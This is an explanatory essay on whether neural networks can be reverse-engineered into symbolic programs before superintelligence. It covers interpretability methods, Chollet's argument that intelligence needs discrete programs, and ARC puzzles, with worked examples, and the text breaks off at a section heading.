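# Whether neural networks can be turned into symbolic programs before superintelligence, and Chollet's case for symbolic structure in intelligence

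## What it means to turn a neural network into a program

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which training sets through repeated small corrections. Neural networks now write text, recognise images and predict the shapes of proteins, but nobody wrote down the steps they follow. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover those steps. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The field's most ambitious aim is to recover a symbolic program, which is a finite set of explicit steps over named variables that a computer can run and a person can check. Researchers disagree about whether trained networks contain such programs, and about whether anyone could recover them before superintelligence, meaning an AI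 system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

In ordinary software, a programmer writes source code and a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that the computer executes. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, pointed out in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, that training produces a neural network without source code. Developers choose an objective, and an optimisation procedure sets the network's numbers directly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, repeats Olah's saying that generative AI systems are grown more than built.

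### How a network computes

The network's adjustable numbers are called weights. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple non-linear function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The neuron's output is called its activation. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. In a network that sorts photographs, an early layer might respond to edges and a later one to wheels.

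Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer computes something from this list and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this continually updated list the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's original numbers and the outputs of all earlier layers. The layers communicate through the stream, which does no processing of its own.

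Some layers of a transformer consist of ordinary neurons. The others are attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and each contains several heads that work independently. For token *i*, a head computes a set of weights *A<sub>ij</sub>* over the tokens up to that point and adds

*W<sub>O</sub>* Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *A<sub>ij</sub>* *W<sub>V</sub>* *x<sub>j</sub>*

to the stream, where *x<sub>j</sub>* is the stream at token *j* and the matrices *W<sub>V</sub>* and *W<sub>O</sub>* determine what the head copies and in what form. Elhage and colleagues give a small example. Their models have a single token for "Ralph" with a space in front, but split the name into "R" and "alph" where no space precedes it, as after an opening quotation mark. When the current token is "R", some heads put a high weight on an earlier "Ralph" and raise the probability that "alph" comes next.

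### Features, circuits and ablation

A feature is a direction or pattern in a network's activations that represents some property of the input. A standard example is the curve detector in vision networks, which responds to images that contain a curve. Olah (2022) says in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* that a satisfying definition is hard to find. Limiting features to properties people can put into words excludes anything a network represents that humans have no concept for. But if any function of the input counts, "car and cat" is as good a feature as "car".

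A circuit is a small set of network components, and the connections between them, that does one identifiable job. One example is a set of curve detectors and the weights that combine them into a detector for a more complex shape.

Circuits are hard to read partly because many neurons represent more than one feature. A network can store more features than a layer has neurons by having each neuron take part in many features, which researchers call superposition. One neuron might respond both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. According to *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, this sharing causes the network few problems as long as each feature is rarely active, since two rare features seldom interfere. But it means researchers cannot identify features just by inspecting single neurons. One widely used response is to train sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks meant to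 separate the mixed features.

Finding a pattern in the activations does not prove that the network uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not use the word. To test whether a network uses a pattern, researchers intervene on its activations. In an ablation, they set a component's activation to zero or to its average value and measure how the output changes. If the network still predicts "alph" after researchers ablate a head, either that head did not produce the prediction or another head can also produce it. A proposed program is therefore faithful to the extent that it matches both the network's outputs and its responses to such interventions.

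### Why translation alone is trivial

Exclusive-or is the function that returns 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. No linear function computes it, so textbooks use it to show why networks need a hidden layer. Cinar and Gaussier (2017) reproduce in their lecture slides a solution with two hidden neurons from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. With s = x1 + x2, the network is

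y = ReLU(s) − 2 ReLU(s − 1).

Two zeros give s = 0 and y = 0. A single 1 gives s = 1 and y = 1. Two ones give s = 2 and y = 2 − 2 = 0. The same network is also a program with three branches:

```
if s <= 0:    return 0
elif s <= 1:  return s
else:         return 2 - s
```

The two agree on every pair of real numbers, binary or not.

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network (one in which signals run only from input to output) can be rewritten as a decision tree that gives the same output for every input. A ReLU neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, with output equal to its input. Once the on-off pattern of the neurons is fixed, the whole network is one linear formula. A program can therefore test the neurons one after another and apply the formula for the pattern it finds. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz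 and colleagues, 2025) extends the construction to convolutional and recurrent networks and provides an algorithm that carries it out.

The difficulty is that the program can be extremely long, because n neurons have up to 2<sup>n</sup> on-off patterns. *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (2024) counts 2<sup>n+1</sup> − 1 nodes in the tree for a single hidden layer of n neurons. Of these, 2<sup>n</sup> are end points, each with its own formula. These counts are upper limits. The exclusive-or network has two neurons and four conceivable patterns, but only three occur, because s − 1 cannot be positive when s is not. In general, n neurons that all read the same sum s can divide the number line into at most n + 1 pieces. But if each neuron reads an independent input, all 2<sup>n</sup> patterns can occur, and 300 neurons would give about 10<sup>90</sup> branches, more than the usual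 estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, reached the same result from the opposite direction, showing that M neurons can represent a decision tree with 2<sup>M</sup> end points because the branches share parameters. On this view, the network is a compressed form of the tree, and converting it into a tree unpacks it. Monke and colleagues grant that their trees may be too complex to understand, since each node tests a weighted mixture of many inputs. They use the trees to calculate how much each input contributed to a decision, which is a much smaller result than a readable program.

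Transformers present the same obstacle in a different form. Elhage and colleagues took a simplified transformer with one attention layer and no ordinary neurons, and rewrote each attention head as two tables. The first table records, for every pair of tokens, how strongly the head attends to the earlier token from the later one. The second records how much the earlier token, when attended to, raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, but the tables are too large for anyone to hold in their head. Elhage and colleagues describe the result as "a giant pile of cards" and compare their understanding of the model to knowing how to query a large database.

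The researchers did learn something from parts of the tables. A single head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the two tables cannot represent which ending goes with which preposition. The researchers often found errors of this type.

Millière and Buckner argue that one could in principle write out a language model as one enormous composite function, but that the formula would explain nothing about why the model behaves as it does in a given context. So a program for the network always exists, but whether a short one exists is an open question.

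### Five grades of success

People who speak of turning a network into a program have different achievements in mind. Five need separate names.

| Grade | What it requires | What it may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact translation | The same output as the network on every input | Any limit on length |
| Short faithful program | A close match in outputs and under intervention, with a description length well below that of the weights | Variables that mean anything to a person |
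| Readable program | Steps and variables that a person can name and check | Brevity |
| Partial program with a remainder | A faithful account of some of the computation, and a measure of what it leaves unexplained | The behaviour that matters most, if that lies in the remainder |
| Newly written program | The same job done to the same standard | Any information about the network |

Description length here means the number of bits or lines needed to write a program in full, including its tables and constants. If tables and constants didn't count, every transformer would have a short description, because the code to run one takes only a few pages when its billions of weights are supplied separately.

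A program can meet one of these grades without meeting the others. A short program may be unreadable because its variables match nothing people have a word for, and a readable one may run to millions of lines. Extraction means recovering a program from a network that was trained in the ordinary way, so a newly written program can be perfect at the task without being an extraction. For example, anyone can write `return x1 != x2` for exclusive-or, and it is correct on all four binary inputs. But it does not describe what the network does. The network adds its inputs together and returns 1 when both are 0.5, whereas this program returns false.

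Kowalska and Kwaśnicka judge that current research addresses only fragments of the full reverse-engineering goal. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: breaking the network into simpler parts, forming hypotheses about what each part does, and testing those hypotheses. The paper uses "decomposition" for the first step only. Decomposition in the fuller sense requires all three, because it means describing a trained network as parts with stated jobs and connections that together reproduce its behaviour. Even the first step is difficult, because networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers, and researchers have to discover the parts before they can describe them.

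### Reverse compilation

The hope for a full, readable program owes much to Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019. That year, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote up Olah's views in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019). Hubinger warned that the account was his own interpretation, but Olah commented that he found it pretty accurate. The post compares the goal to running a compiler backwards, turning a network into code that people can understand. The code might be as large as the Linux kernel, with tens of millions of lines, but it would be faithful to the network. Olah's work on vision models had given him the intuition that networks do seem to learn meaningful features, and that someone willing to spend the effort could inspect every neuron and understand them all.

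Olah's 2022 essay compares a neural network to a compiled program. The weights correspond to the binary, the architecture to the machine that runs it, the activations to the machine's memory, and features to variables. Olah also answers the problem of the explosion of branches. A programmer who reverse engineers a binary does not tabulate its behaviour over every possible input, because the code describes that behaviour without growing exponentially. For both binaries and networks, the hard part is dividing memory into variables and working out what each one holds. A reader who does not know what x and y are cannot understand a statement such as y = x + 5.

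Some early results encouraged him. In an interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he said that researchers had understood parts of networks well enough to write the weights by hand, a demanding test. Anthropic later began its work on language models by asking, in a summary quoted in *Transformer Circuits*, whether transformers could become "human-understandable computer programs".

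The analogy between a trained network and an operating system's binary is weakest in how each is made. People write an operating system in readable code before compiling it, but a trained network has no such earlier version. Success in reverse engineering large binaries is good evidence that size alone need not prevent it, but it isn't evidence that a readable version of a given network exists.

Wei Dai, a commenter on Hubinger's post, had a different objection, that networks are continuous while code such as the Linux kernel is discrete. The project seemed impossible to him if "faithful" meant identical outputs, and he also could not see how it would work if the word meant capturing the important elements.

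Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, answered that faithfulness is a matter of degree, and that rounding in computer arithmetic makes an exact match impossible anyway. His working standard was a drop-in replacement that leaves the network's final accuracy unchanged, so researchers could round some weights and delete those that have no effect. He added that the team had numerical code in mind, and that people understand numerical algorithms perfectly well, such as SIFT, a method for finding distinctive points in images.

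This answers the strict form of the objection, since the three-branch program above is ordinary code and reproduces a continuous function exactly. But Goh's standard is too loose. On binary inputs, `return x1 != x2` would also be a drop-in replacement with no loss of accuracy. Goh did say that his team had no interest in approximations, but an accuracy test alone cannot rule them out, so interventions on the network's parts are also needed. Wei Dai's worry also still applies in a weaker form, because numerical code with a billion unexplained constants is still code. Only work on actual networks can show whether those constants reduce to a few named cases.

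### Four separate questions

People arguing about reverse compilation often conflate four questions that can have different answers. The first is whether a trained network contains a short program. The answer depends only on the network, not on the tools people have.

A network could be orderly inside and still resist every available method of extracting its program. Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post on the same forum, noted that people have concepts they find easy to understand, but neuroscientists still struggle to recover those concepts from the wiring and chemistry of the brain. Filan also doubted that manual inspection of weights and neurons, which Olah's team had relied on, would scale.

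Timing also matters. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* includes a graph of how Olah expected interpretability to change as models improve. He expected very simple models to be easy to read and somewhat larger ones to be confusing, because they lack the capacity to represent the right concepts and use muddled substitutes. Stronger models would then become clearer up to roughly human performance, after which their concepts would become alien and harder to understand. His evidence was that InceptionV1, a stronger image classifier, was more readable than the older AlexNet. Filan thought this was weak evidence for a claim about systems at or above human level, since nobody could yet say how those classifiers build their apparent concepts. If Olah is roughly right, the method has to mature before AI moves far past human ability, because afterwards each program becomes harder to read.

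The remaining question is whether general intelligence requires symbolic programs at all, and dissecting one network cannot settle it. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, argues that general intelligence requires discrete, reusable programs. If he is right, a superintelligent system must have such programs somewhere, but they might be in a separate search component that writes them out in plain code, while the neural network itself stays opaque. Otherwise, networks could reach superintelligence without containing any short program.

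## Chollet's argument that intelligence needs symbolic programs

Chollet, who wrote the Keras deep-learning library, bases his case for symbolic programs on three claims. The first is that intelligence is the efficient acquisition of new skills, so high skill at a known task is no evidence of it. The second is that acquiring skills efficiently in unfamiliar situations takes discrete programs, whose parts a system can extract and recombine. The third is that a deep network is a curve fitted to examples, which makes it poorly suited to representing such programs. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two, and most of the disagreement is about the third.

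### Skill and intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), in which Chollet set out his definition, begins by criticising how AI researchers measure progress. Developers who know the test in advance can raise a system's score without making it better at handling new tasks, either by writing in the necessary knowledge by hand or by supplying enormous amounts of training data. Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, says that in the extreme case of near-infinite training data, even nearest-neighbour search, which copies the answer from the most similar stored example, could play video games at a superhuman level. *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* (Knoop and Chollet, 2024) compares skill to a road network, which connects a fixed set of places, and intelligence to a road-building company, which can connect new places as the need arises.

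Chollet thinks even general intelligence is general only over some range of tasks. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a small set of points but bad at finding the longest one, although the two puzzles look alike. He therefore defines intelligence relative to a chosen range of tasks, and proposes comparing machines with people on tasks that need only the knowledge humans are born with. He takes his list of that knowledge from developmental psychology, and it covers objects, agents with goals, small numbers and basic geometry.

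### The formula

The definition distinguishes an intelligent system from a skill program, which people often confuse. An intelligent system learns, and for a particular task it produces a skill program that maps situations to responses. When a developer trains a network to play a game, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program.

To measure how much a system has learned, Chollet uses algorithmic complexity. *H*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x*, and *H*(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* when it has *y* as a free input. Let *Sol* be the shortest program that solves the task to the required standard, *Train* the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and *S*<sub>0</sub> the learning system before training. The generalisation difficulty of the task is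 then

*GD* = *H*(*Sol* | *Train*, *S*<sub>0</sub>) / *H*(*Sol*).

Chollet describes this as the share of the solution that the training-time program explains, but his formula gives the share left unexplained. In his discussion, as in the formula, the difficulty is zero if the simplest program that fits the examples also passes the test.

He illustrates a non-zero difficulty with points on a line. A learner sees that −0.75 is False and 0.15 is True. The rule `x > 0` fits both and is about as short as a rule can be, but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is True. A longer program that stores the examples and copies the nearest one gets it right, since −0.1 is closer to 0.15. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future requires a longer program. The example shows that the shortest rule that fits the data can fail, but it doesn't prove his broader conclusion, because `x > 0`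 would have beaten the longer program if the third point had been False.

Priors are the share of the solution that the system already holds before training:

*P* = [*H*(*Sol*) − *H*(*Sol* | *S*<sub>0</sub>)] / *H*(*Sol*).

Experience is the relevant new information that training offers, added up step by step, where *S<sub>t</sub>* is the system at step *t*:

*E* = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> [*H*(*Sol* | *S<sub>t</sub>*) − *H*(*Sol* | *S<sub>t</sub>*, *data<sub>t</sub>*)] / *H*(*Sol*).

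Repetition costs a fast learner nothing, because information it has already absorbed is no longer new to it. A slow learner that failed to absorb the same information pays for it again. The intelligence of the system is

*I* = Avg<sub>*T*</sub> [ *ω<sub>T</sub>* *θ<sub>T</sub>* Σ<sub>*C*</sub> *p<sub>C</sub>* *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ],

where the average runs over tasks *T*, *θ<sub>T</sub>* is the required skill, *ω<sub>T</sub>* is the value that the evaluator places on it, and *p<sub>C</sub>* is the probability of each course of training *C* that ends in success.

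Suppose there is only one task, its shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and *ω<sub>T</sub>* *θ<sub>T</sub>* is 1. Two learners start with 200 of those bits and see examples that carry the other 800. The fast learner absorbs them in one pass, while the slow learner absorbs nothing until the sixth pass and so accumulates 4,800 bits of experience. Both end with the same skill. Suppose also that the shortest program that fits the examples, together with the starting system, leaves half the solution unexplained. A third system has the whole solution built in.

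| | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.5 / 5.0 = 0.1 |
| Solution built in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 / 1 = 0 |

The third system gets every answer right and scores zero, because nothing remained for it to learn.

Nobody can evaluate this formula exactly, since no algorithm computes *H* in general, and Chollet speaks only of computable approximations. The formula also leaves out computing time and energy, which he says others could add. He presents the definition as a useful guide, not as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper in dialogue form, grants that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it.

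The formula does not favour code over networks. A training procedure that produced good networks from very few examples would score highly, whatever the networks' internal structure. Chollet's argument for symbolic programs therefore needs a further claim about what makes efficient learning possible.

### Two kinds of abstraction

Chollet holds that a learner gets from particular cases to general ideas by comparing things, and that it can compare them in two ways.

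Value-centric abstraction compares things by similarity, measured as a continuous distance. For example, a person who keeps finding beetles in the garden groups those that look alike and forms a typical example of each group. They then place a new beetle in the group whose typical example it most resembles. This kind of comparison is fast and approximate. Chollet thinks perception, intuition and all of modern machine learning work this way.

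Program-centric abstraction means finding structure that matches exactly. For example, one program might double every number in a list, and another might capitalise every word in a list. The numbers do not resemble the words, but both programs apply some operation to each item in turn, so a programmer can write that piece once and reuse it. In Chollet's terms, each program is a graph of operations, and the shared piece is a subgraph of both. Two examples can be enough to find it, whereas comparison by similarity needs many to give reliable results.

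Chollet says that nearly all thinking mixes intuition with step-by-step reasoning. A chess player calculates a few lines of play step by step and uses intuition to choose which ones to calculate. Each kind of thinking does badly at tasks suited to the other. For example, someone who tried to recognise handwritten digits in Python without machine learning might write thousands of lines of code to count loops and locate centres of mass, and Chollet guesses that the program would reach about 90% accuracy.

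Chollet explains why recombining old pieces should be enough for new situations with what he calls the kaleidoscope hypothesis. A kaleidoscope makes endless patterns from a few glass beads, and he believes that the world likewise consists of a fairly small number of "atoms of meaning" in ever-changing combinations. Someone from the seventeenth century might describe a jet aircraft, for example, by combining familiar ideas and calling it a loud metal bird that does not flap its wings. Intelligence then consists of extracting these atoms from experience and recombining them on the spot. Chollet supports the hypothesis with analogies of this type and with similarities in nature, such as those between electromagnetism and gravity. These examples make the hypothesis plausible, but they do not establish how many atoms there are or whether all of them are discrete.

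### What a fitted curve gets wrong

*Deep Learning with Python* describes a deep network as a large parametric curve that training bends until it passes close to the examples. The network can interpolate, so it gives sensible answers for new inputs that fall among the examples, but its output quickly stops making sense for inputs further away. Chollet accepts that networks acquire abstractions during training, although they need far more data than people do. But he says they can't recombine those abstractions at all when they are given a new input.

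His clearest example is multi-digit addition, such as 4357 + 8936, which the network receives as a string of characters. The school method starts from the right with 7 + 6, which is 13, so you write 3 and carry 1. Next, 5 + 3 + 1 is 9, and 3 + 9 is 12, so you write 2 and carry 1. Finally, 4 + 8 + 1 is 13, which gives 13293. The same rule works for any digits and any length.

Addition with carrying is hard to fit with a smooth curve because raising one digit by one can change every digit of the answer. For example, 4444 + 5555 is 9999, but 4445 + 5555 is 10000. There are 100 million pairs of numbers between 0 and 9999, so a training set of a few hundred thousand pairs covers less than 1% of them. Chollet expects a transformer trained on such a set to become very accurate but still make occasional mistakes, because it interpolates between examples and never learns the exact rule. He adds that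 large language models were about 70% accurate when they could not run code, and did better on sums with more common digits. The 70% figure is old, and the pattern of errors is better evidence for his view, since a system that used the school method should not do better on common digits.

The difficulty of addition comes partly from how the numbers are represented. A single linear neuron can add two numbers exactly if each is given as a quantity, because addition is linear. If the numbers are given as digits, adding them requires a procedure that handles places and carries.

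Sorting also raises the problem of length generalisation, which means performing correctly on inputs longer than any in training. A few lines of Python can sort a list of any length. Chollet says that a network with the right architecture and a great deal of data can learn to sort five numbers, but that it still makes occasional mistakes and must be trained again to sort ten.

A more recent experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reports on a Tufts University paper on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of pieces one at a time without placing a larger piece on a smaller one. A system that combined neural networks with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95% of the time, against 34% for the better of two neural models that control robots. On a four-block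 version it had not seen, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and both neural models failed. The hybrid came with a planner, whereas the neural models had to learn to plan, so the result shows only what these models learned from their training and doesn't establish what a network could learn.

### Search guided by a network

Chollet's remedy is program synthesis, which means searching a space of programs for one that fits given examples or a specification. He wants to combine it with deep learning, and The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes much the same design as his textbook:

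1. A deep network extracts reusable abstractions from large datasets and stores them in a shared library.
2. When a new problem arrives, a network proposes candidate solutions, which narrows the search.
3. A discrete search assembles pieces from the library into complete programs and tests them against the problem's examples until one fits.
4. If the system keeps writing similar subroutines for different tasks, it writes a general version and adds it to the library.

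The network is needed because blind search is only practical for short programs. If a language has 100 operations, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences of ten operations. If a network could narrow each choice to three plausible operations, only 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, would remain. Knoop and Chollet compare this to using a map of the Paris metro. The stations and lines are discrete, but a flat map lets a traveller guess the right direction at a glance and then check the exact route. The comparison holds only if useful programs lie near other useful programs, as stations do. Chollet thinks the evidence so far suggests that they do, but his confidence in the whole scheme depends on it.

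Such a system would write its solutions as programs, but Chollet allows the library to contain trained networks as well as ordinary code. So a program could have a clear structure and still call a subroutine that nobody understands.

### Ndea and symbolic descent

Chollet and Mike Knoop founded a laboratory, Ndea, to pursue this work. In its founding statement, Ndea said its first goal was to merge deep learning and program synthesis. A company text on the job board Zero G Talent calls the two "equally important" and compares program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning around 2012.

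Chollet later said that Ndea wants to replace the parametric curve itself with the shortest symbolic model that explains the data, according to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-written summary of his 2026 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator. Gradient descent, the usual training method, cannot find such models because it makes small adjustments to continuous numbers, so Ndea is developing a substitute that Chollet calls symbolic descent. He expects it to need less data and less computing power to run, and to generalise better, but according to the summary, the perceived chance of immediate success is only about 10–15%.

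These statements give the method's name and aim, but Summify's account does not explain how symbolic descent chooses its next step, what language the models use, or how well any of them perform. Outsiders therefore cannot judge from it whether the method works.

The aim also seems to conflict with the 2019 paper. Summify links symbolic descent to the minimum description length principle, which says that the shortest model of the data is the most likely to generalise. *On the Measure of Intelligence* warned that a system which only finds the simplest program consistent with its data can do well only on tasks with zero generalisation difficulty. The two positions may be compatible, because the 2019 warning is about the examples from a single task. The shortest model of a very large and varied dataset might need general-purpose parts that the shortest model of one task would drop. Summify does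 not report Chollet making this argument, though.

Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes a small, related system called AlexNot, which uses no neural networks. It runs an evolutionary search, guided by hand-built pattern-matchers, for the programs that best compress a dataset, and people can read every step of its reasoning. It scored 13.33% on the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. A version for time-series data rediscovered known differential equations from sparse and noisy measurements. Searching for short programs can therefore solve some problems, but Case and Danger do not recommend a return to purely symbolic AI, and their system did better when combined with a neural one.

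### What the argument implies for decomposition

If Chollet is right about neural networks, a network contains either a smooth surface with no programs or a great many fragments of programs. In the first case, there is nothing to extract except the giant decision tree that every ReLU network has. In the second, extraction would produce a patchwork.

Overall, Chollet's texts support the patchwork, though some passages favour the first possibility. *Deep Learning with Python* calls a network a chain of simple, continuous geometric transformations, and says that deep learning has "basically no ability to generate program-centric abstraction". But the same book also says that a language model has collected millions of small text-processing programs during training. Knoop and Chollet call such a model a "database of skill programs". They add that it has too few parameters to store each program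 separately, so training forces it to express new programs using pieces of old ones.

Chollet uses the word "program" broadly. In his 2019 paper, a program can be any function from situations to responses, including a whole trained network. In his 2024 talk, the programs are "vector functions". Neither kind needs named variables or steps that a person can check. His millions of programs are therefore not yet the symbolic programs that extraction aims to produce, and he describes them as too brittle to build on.

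The patchwork would also be long. If a model held three million fragments and each took ten lines to describe, the patchwork would be 30 million lines, about the size of the Linux kernel, which Hubinger used as a comparison in his account of Olah's hopes. Pieces shared between fragments would shorten it. But Chollet says the model can interpolate between any two of its stored programs to produce endless intermediate ones, and a list of fragments would leave that blending in the remainder.

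Researchers could test for a patchwork by disabling part of the network. Suppose a network adds numbers and one component seems to handle carrying. If that component is a subroutine, disabling it should spoil every sum that needs a carry, however unusual the digits. In a patchwork, disabling it would spoil only some of those sums, because other fragments handle the rest. The short method taught in school would then be a new program for the task rather than one extracted from the network, and a faithful extraction would have to reproduce the network's mistakes as well.

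If, as Chollet argues, only a discrete program can give exact answers far from the training data, then a network that gives such answers probably contains one, though he does not dwell on this implication. Every success where he expects failure would therefore count against his view of networks and in favour of decomposition. The inference depends on how thorough the test is, because a large enough patchwork can look exact on the inputs that researchers try.

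His view is less encouraging about turning perception networks into programs. If thousands of lines of code recognise handwritten digits worse than a small network does, a program that faithfully reproduces a vision model may have to be long, even if every part of it is orderly.

### Networks can compute discrete steps

The most direct reply to Chollet is that a curve can carry out a discrete procedure exactly. Let *s* be the sum of two digits and any carry from the column to their right, so that *s* is a whole number from 0 to 19. Two ReLU neurons compute the next carry:

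carry = ReLU(*s* − 9) − ReLU(*s* − 10).

When *s* is 9 or less, both terms are 0, so the carry is 0. For any larger *s*, the carry is 1. For example, when *s* is 13, it is 4 − 3 = 1. The digit to write down is *s* − 10 × carry. Four copies of this step in a row add any two four-digit numbers without error.

Chollet accepts the general point, writing that one could reason "by embedding discrete programs in continuous manifolds", much as a polynomial with enough coefficients can pass through any set of points. He also calls the two kinds of abstraction a spectrum. But he objects that most such networks would be impractically large, or that training would not find them. Length is also a problem in the construction above, because each extra digit needs another copy of the step, whereas a program repeats a loop. Chollet notes that recurrent networks have such a loop, but he still considers them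 extremely limited. A language model that writes out intermediate steps can also apply the same weights repeatedly. Since 2024, Chollet has distinguished systems that search or adapt during the test from networks with fixed weights that answer directly, and he says OpenAI's o3 model shows signs of real fluid intelligence.

So the disagreement is about what training finds, and no argument about what curves can represent will settle that.

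### Fodor and Pylyshyn, and a reply from cognitive science

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had a similar dispute with neural-network researchers in 1988. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) recounts their point that human thought is systematic. For example, anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system has this property by construction, because it applies one rule to interchangeable parts. The neural networks of the time lacked it, so Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that they were not viable models of the mind. Critics replied either that specialised networks could be more systematic than the two had claimed, or that people are less so.

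Fodor and Pylyshyn were writing about human minds, while Chollet is writing about how to build intelligent machines and puts much more weight on how little data a learner needs. But all three start from the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways, and hold that ordinary networks lack it.

Griffiths and colleagues think that modern networks have undermined the older argument. Language models combine concepts that are unlikely to have appeared together in training. For example, one wrote a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. About 67% of the sentences generated by GPT-2, an early language model, had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Networks trained on many related tasks, so that they learn how to learn, can pick up symbolic rules from a few examples. People also fall short of the symbolic ideal. They lose track of deeply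 nested sentences, and their knowledge of the world distorts their judgements of logical validity.

The paper also reports weaknesses. Capital letters or misspellings can change how a model responds to a dangerous request, which is closer to the piecemeal behaviour that Fodor and Pylyshyn described. Language models train on trillions of words, while a human learner needs roughly 10 to 100 million. Griffiths and colleagues answer that, once trained, a network can learn new tasks from a few examples. Chollet's formula would still count the relevant part of that training as the model's priors or experience, so the reply weakens his claim about what networks can do more than his claim about efficiency.

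Griffiths and colleagues base their larger proposal on a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr. A computational-level description gives the problem a system solves, such as adding numbers. An algorithmic-level description gives the representations and steps the system uses, such as working from right to left and carrying. They argue that logic, grammar and programs describe the problems that minds face, while networks give an increasingly complete account of how minds and brains approximate the solutions. In their view, modern networks behave in symbol-like ways partly because symbolic systems generated the data the networks learned from.

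A short program could therefore match a network's outputs just because both fit the same problem, as `return x1 != x2` did for exclusive-or. Griffiths and colleagues leave open how often this happens. They think some networks might implement a traditional symbolic system and others might work so differently that symbols have no place in explaining them, but they expect the truth to lie mostly between these extremes. They recommend investigating with interpretability tools, including causal interventions on a network's internal representations.

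## What the ARC puzzles show about neural and symbolic solvers

Chollet created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure intelligence as he defined it in 2019. He wanted puzzles that people could solve with what they learn in early childhood, and that a machine could not master through training beforehand. Researchers have since tried handwritten search programs, neural networks and mixtures of the two on these puzzles and their successors, so the results are a fairly direct test of his case for symbolic programs.

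### A small puzzle and its program

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. The grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and the data files store the ten possible colours as digits. The small puzzle below uses the same format, with 0 for an empty cell.

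```
demonstration 1       demonstration 2       test
0 3 0     0 3 0       0 0 0     0 0 0       2 0 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 3 0       5 0 0  →  5 0 0       0 0 4  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 3 0       0 0 0     5 0 0       0 0 0     ? ? ?
```

In both demonstrations, the colour spreads from the coloured cell down to the bottom of the grid. A short program can do this by going through the rows from the top and filling every empty cell with the colour above it:

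```
def solve(grid):
    out = [row[:] for row in grid]
    for r in range(1, len(out)):
        for c in range(len(out[0])):
            if out[r][c] == 0:
                out[r][c] = out[r-1][c]
    return out
```

For the test grid it returns the rows 2 0 0, 2 0 4 and 2 0 4.

However, both examples also fit another rule, "copy the first row that contains a colour into every row below it", which would erase the 4 on the test grid. Most people would probably choose the first rule, because they see each coloured cell as an object that grows downwards. ARC puzzles rely on shared expectations of this kind. Solvers get two guesses per puzzle, so they can try another rule if their first is wrong.

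ARC-AGI-2 appeared in 2025 and has the same format. Case and Danger explain that its designers removed every puzzle that brute-force search could solve, tested people to measure the puzzles' difficulty, and usually combined two or more hidden rules in one puzzle. For example, a harder version of the puzzle above might spread the colours downwards only if the grid contains an even number of coloured cells.

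ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based video games. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and plan a way to reach it. Their score depends on how many actions they take compared with a human baseline, so pressing buttons at random lowers it.

### Why memorised answers do not help

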